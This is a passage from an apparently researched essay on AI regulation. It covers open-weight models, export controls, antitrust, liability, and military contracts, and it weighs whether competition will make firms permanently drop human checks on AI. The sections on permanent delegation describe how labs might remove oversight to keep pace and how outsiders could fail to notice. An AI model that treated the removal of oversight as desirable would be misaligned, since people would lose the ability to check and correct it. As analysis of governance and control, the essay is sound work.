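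Models that anyone can download raise a harder problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The Commerce Department could make Fable 5 unavailable because customers reached it through Anthropic. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses this control over access once it publishes the weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Large data centres are an obvious candidate, though a small model may not need one.

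Once a model's weights are published, they cannot be recalled, but regulators can still require some human checks on how the model is used. A bank that refuses loans with a downloaded Chinese model still has a licence, an office and customers who can complain. A regulator can require it to have a person make the refusals, just as if it had bought the model from an American company. An anonymous criminal using the same model has no licence, office or customers. Open weights are therefore a serious obstacle to permits for models, but a much smaller one to rules about how banks, insurers and hospitals use them.

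American law may also limit the government's power to require permits for publishing model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. Rules about who decides a loan application would be easier to defend, because they regulate the bank's conduct.

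Firms could in theory avoid a race by agreeing to keep their checks. In the two-firm example, each earned more when both kept the check than when neither did. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and firms risk being sued. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

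Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and companies are generally free to ask the government for a law, even jointly. A private promise between rivals to delay their products would be much legally riskier. Even if the suit fails, it may still make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. The suit does not affect a regulator's role, because firms that obey a common rule do not need to promise each other anything.

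### Why delegation might become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace people across the economy. Dan Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by comparing competition among firms and among armies to evolution. He argues that competitors that give AI more autonomy tend to win, so the systems that need the least supervision spread.

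This argument is strongest for AI research, because an advantage there can grow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI may account for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, at which point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

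Suppose one laboratory works at twice the old pace, while a second keeps human approval for major experiments and works at 1.5 times the old pace. After a year, the second is behind by six months of progress at the old pace. If the first then uses its better models to speed up further, the gap widens. A regulator that arrives two years later may find that nobody outside the leading laboratory understands the work well enough to check it, and that the other laboratories have removed their own checks to keep up.

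The size of the gap depends on how much the check slows research. If approval reduced the pace from 2 to 1.9, the second laboratory would fall behind by little more than a month a year, which its managers might accept in return for fewer accidents. Nobody has published a good estimate of this slowdown. The forecast is also contested, since AI still seems to fail at many short research tasks, judging by Naam's figures. But the argument would also apply later than 2027, in any period when checks slow research substantially, advantages accumulate and outsiders cannot see that the checks have gone.

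### Why ordinary law might still work

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations and laws can adapt, however fast the models improve. They think that firms will often want to control AI because uncontrolled systems make costly mistakes, and that more human work will consist of supervising it. In this view, a thousandfold increase on a benchmark does not mean that a hospital will delegate a thousand times as many decisions.

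Liability strengthens a firm's reason to be careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making AI developers strictly liable for some harms, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. He would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. In the two-firm example, this raises the expected penalty before the disaster happens. Liability works best when someone can trace the harm, so it would help less for the applicant with ten unexplained rejections.

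Regulators can use licensing and market access as leverage even when they can't identify a victim. A doctor needs a licence, an insurer needs permission to sell policies, and a foreign developer needs access to customers. Dutch regulators could fine Uber because it wanted to keep operating in Europe. Utah goes further by granting permission that expires. As with the mortgage servicers, a rule that covers a whole market doesn't favour any company over its rivals.

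This case is persuasive for services with customers, premises and licences, and actual reversals support it. It is weaker where a firm uses AI without selling anything. The main evidence for permanent delegation is a forecast, but the evidence for ordinary law comes mostly from activities that regulators could already see.

### Customers, companies and armies

The disagreement is easier to assess when we separate three uses of AI. The answers below describe typical cases, and a particular system may differ.

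| Condition | Sold to the public | Used inside a firm | Used by rival militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public monopoly deployer | No | No | Yes, within each country |
| Identifiable victim | Often | Sometimes employees, rarely outsiders | Often, but many are foreign |
| Court challenge | Available but slow | Difficult without inside information | Rarely available |
| Slow-moving domain | Depends on the decision | Often for staffing and research, not for network operations | Often not in combat |
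| No foreign rivals | Usually for local services | Not for AI developers | No |

AI sold to the public most resembles ride-hailing and insurance, because a regulator can find the seller and customers can complain. The main threats to human checks here are political delay and the cost of the human alternative, and a government can do something about both.

Inside a firm, the chance that human checks will be restored depends on whether anyone affected can find out they were removed. An employee dismissed by software knows about the dismissal, and California and Colorado now have laws for such cases. If an AI developer stopped reviewing its agents' experiments, perhaps no customer, employee or official would notice. Reporting duties and inspections would matter more there than a right to appeal, and they would have to apply before the developer releases a product.

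Military use is the hardest case because the government, which might require a check, is also the buyer and may want to remove it. In February 2026 the US Defense Department began a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government has since fought in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. This looks like competitive displacement, since a supplier that insisted on a limit lost business to a rival. But OpenAI said its contract also kept people responsible for the use of force, so it is not clear that the check was lost.

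Rival governments can sometimes agree to limit automation. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country has its own reason to want this, because a false alarm could start a war that destroys it. A similar promise about drones or missile defence would be much harder to verify, as the Patriot system shows.
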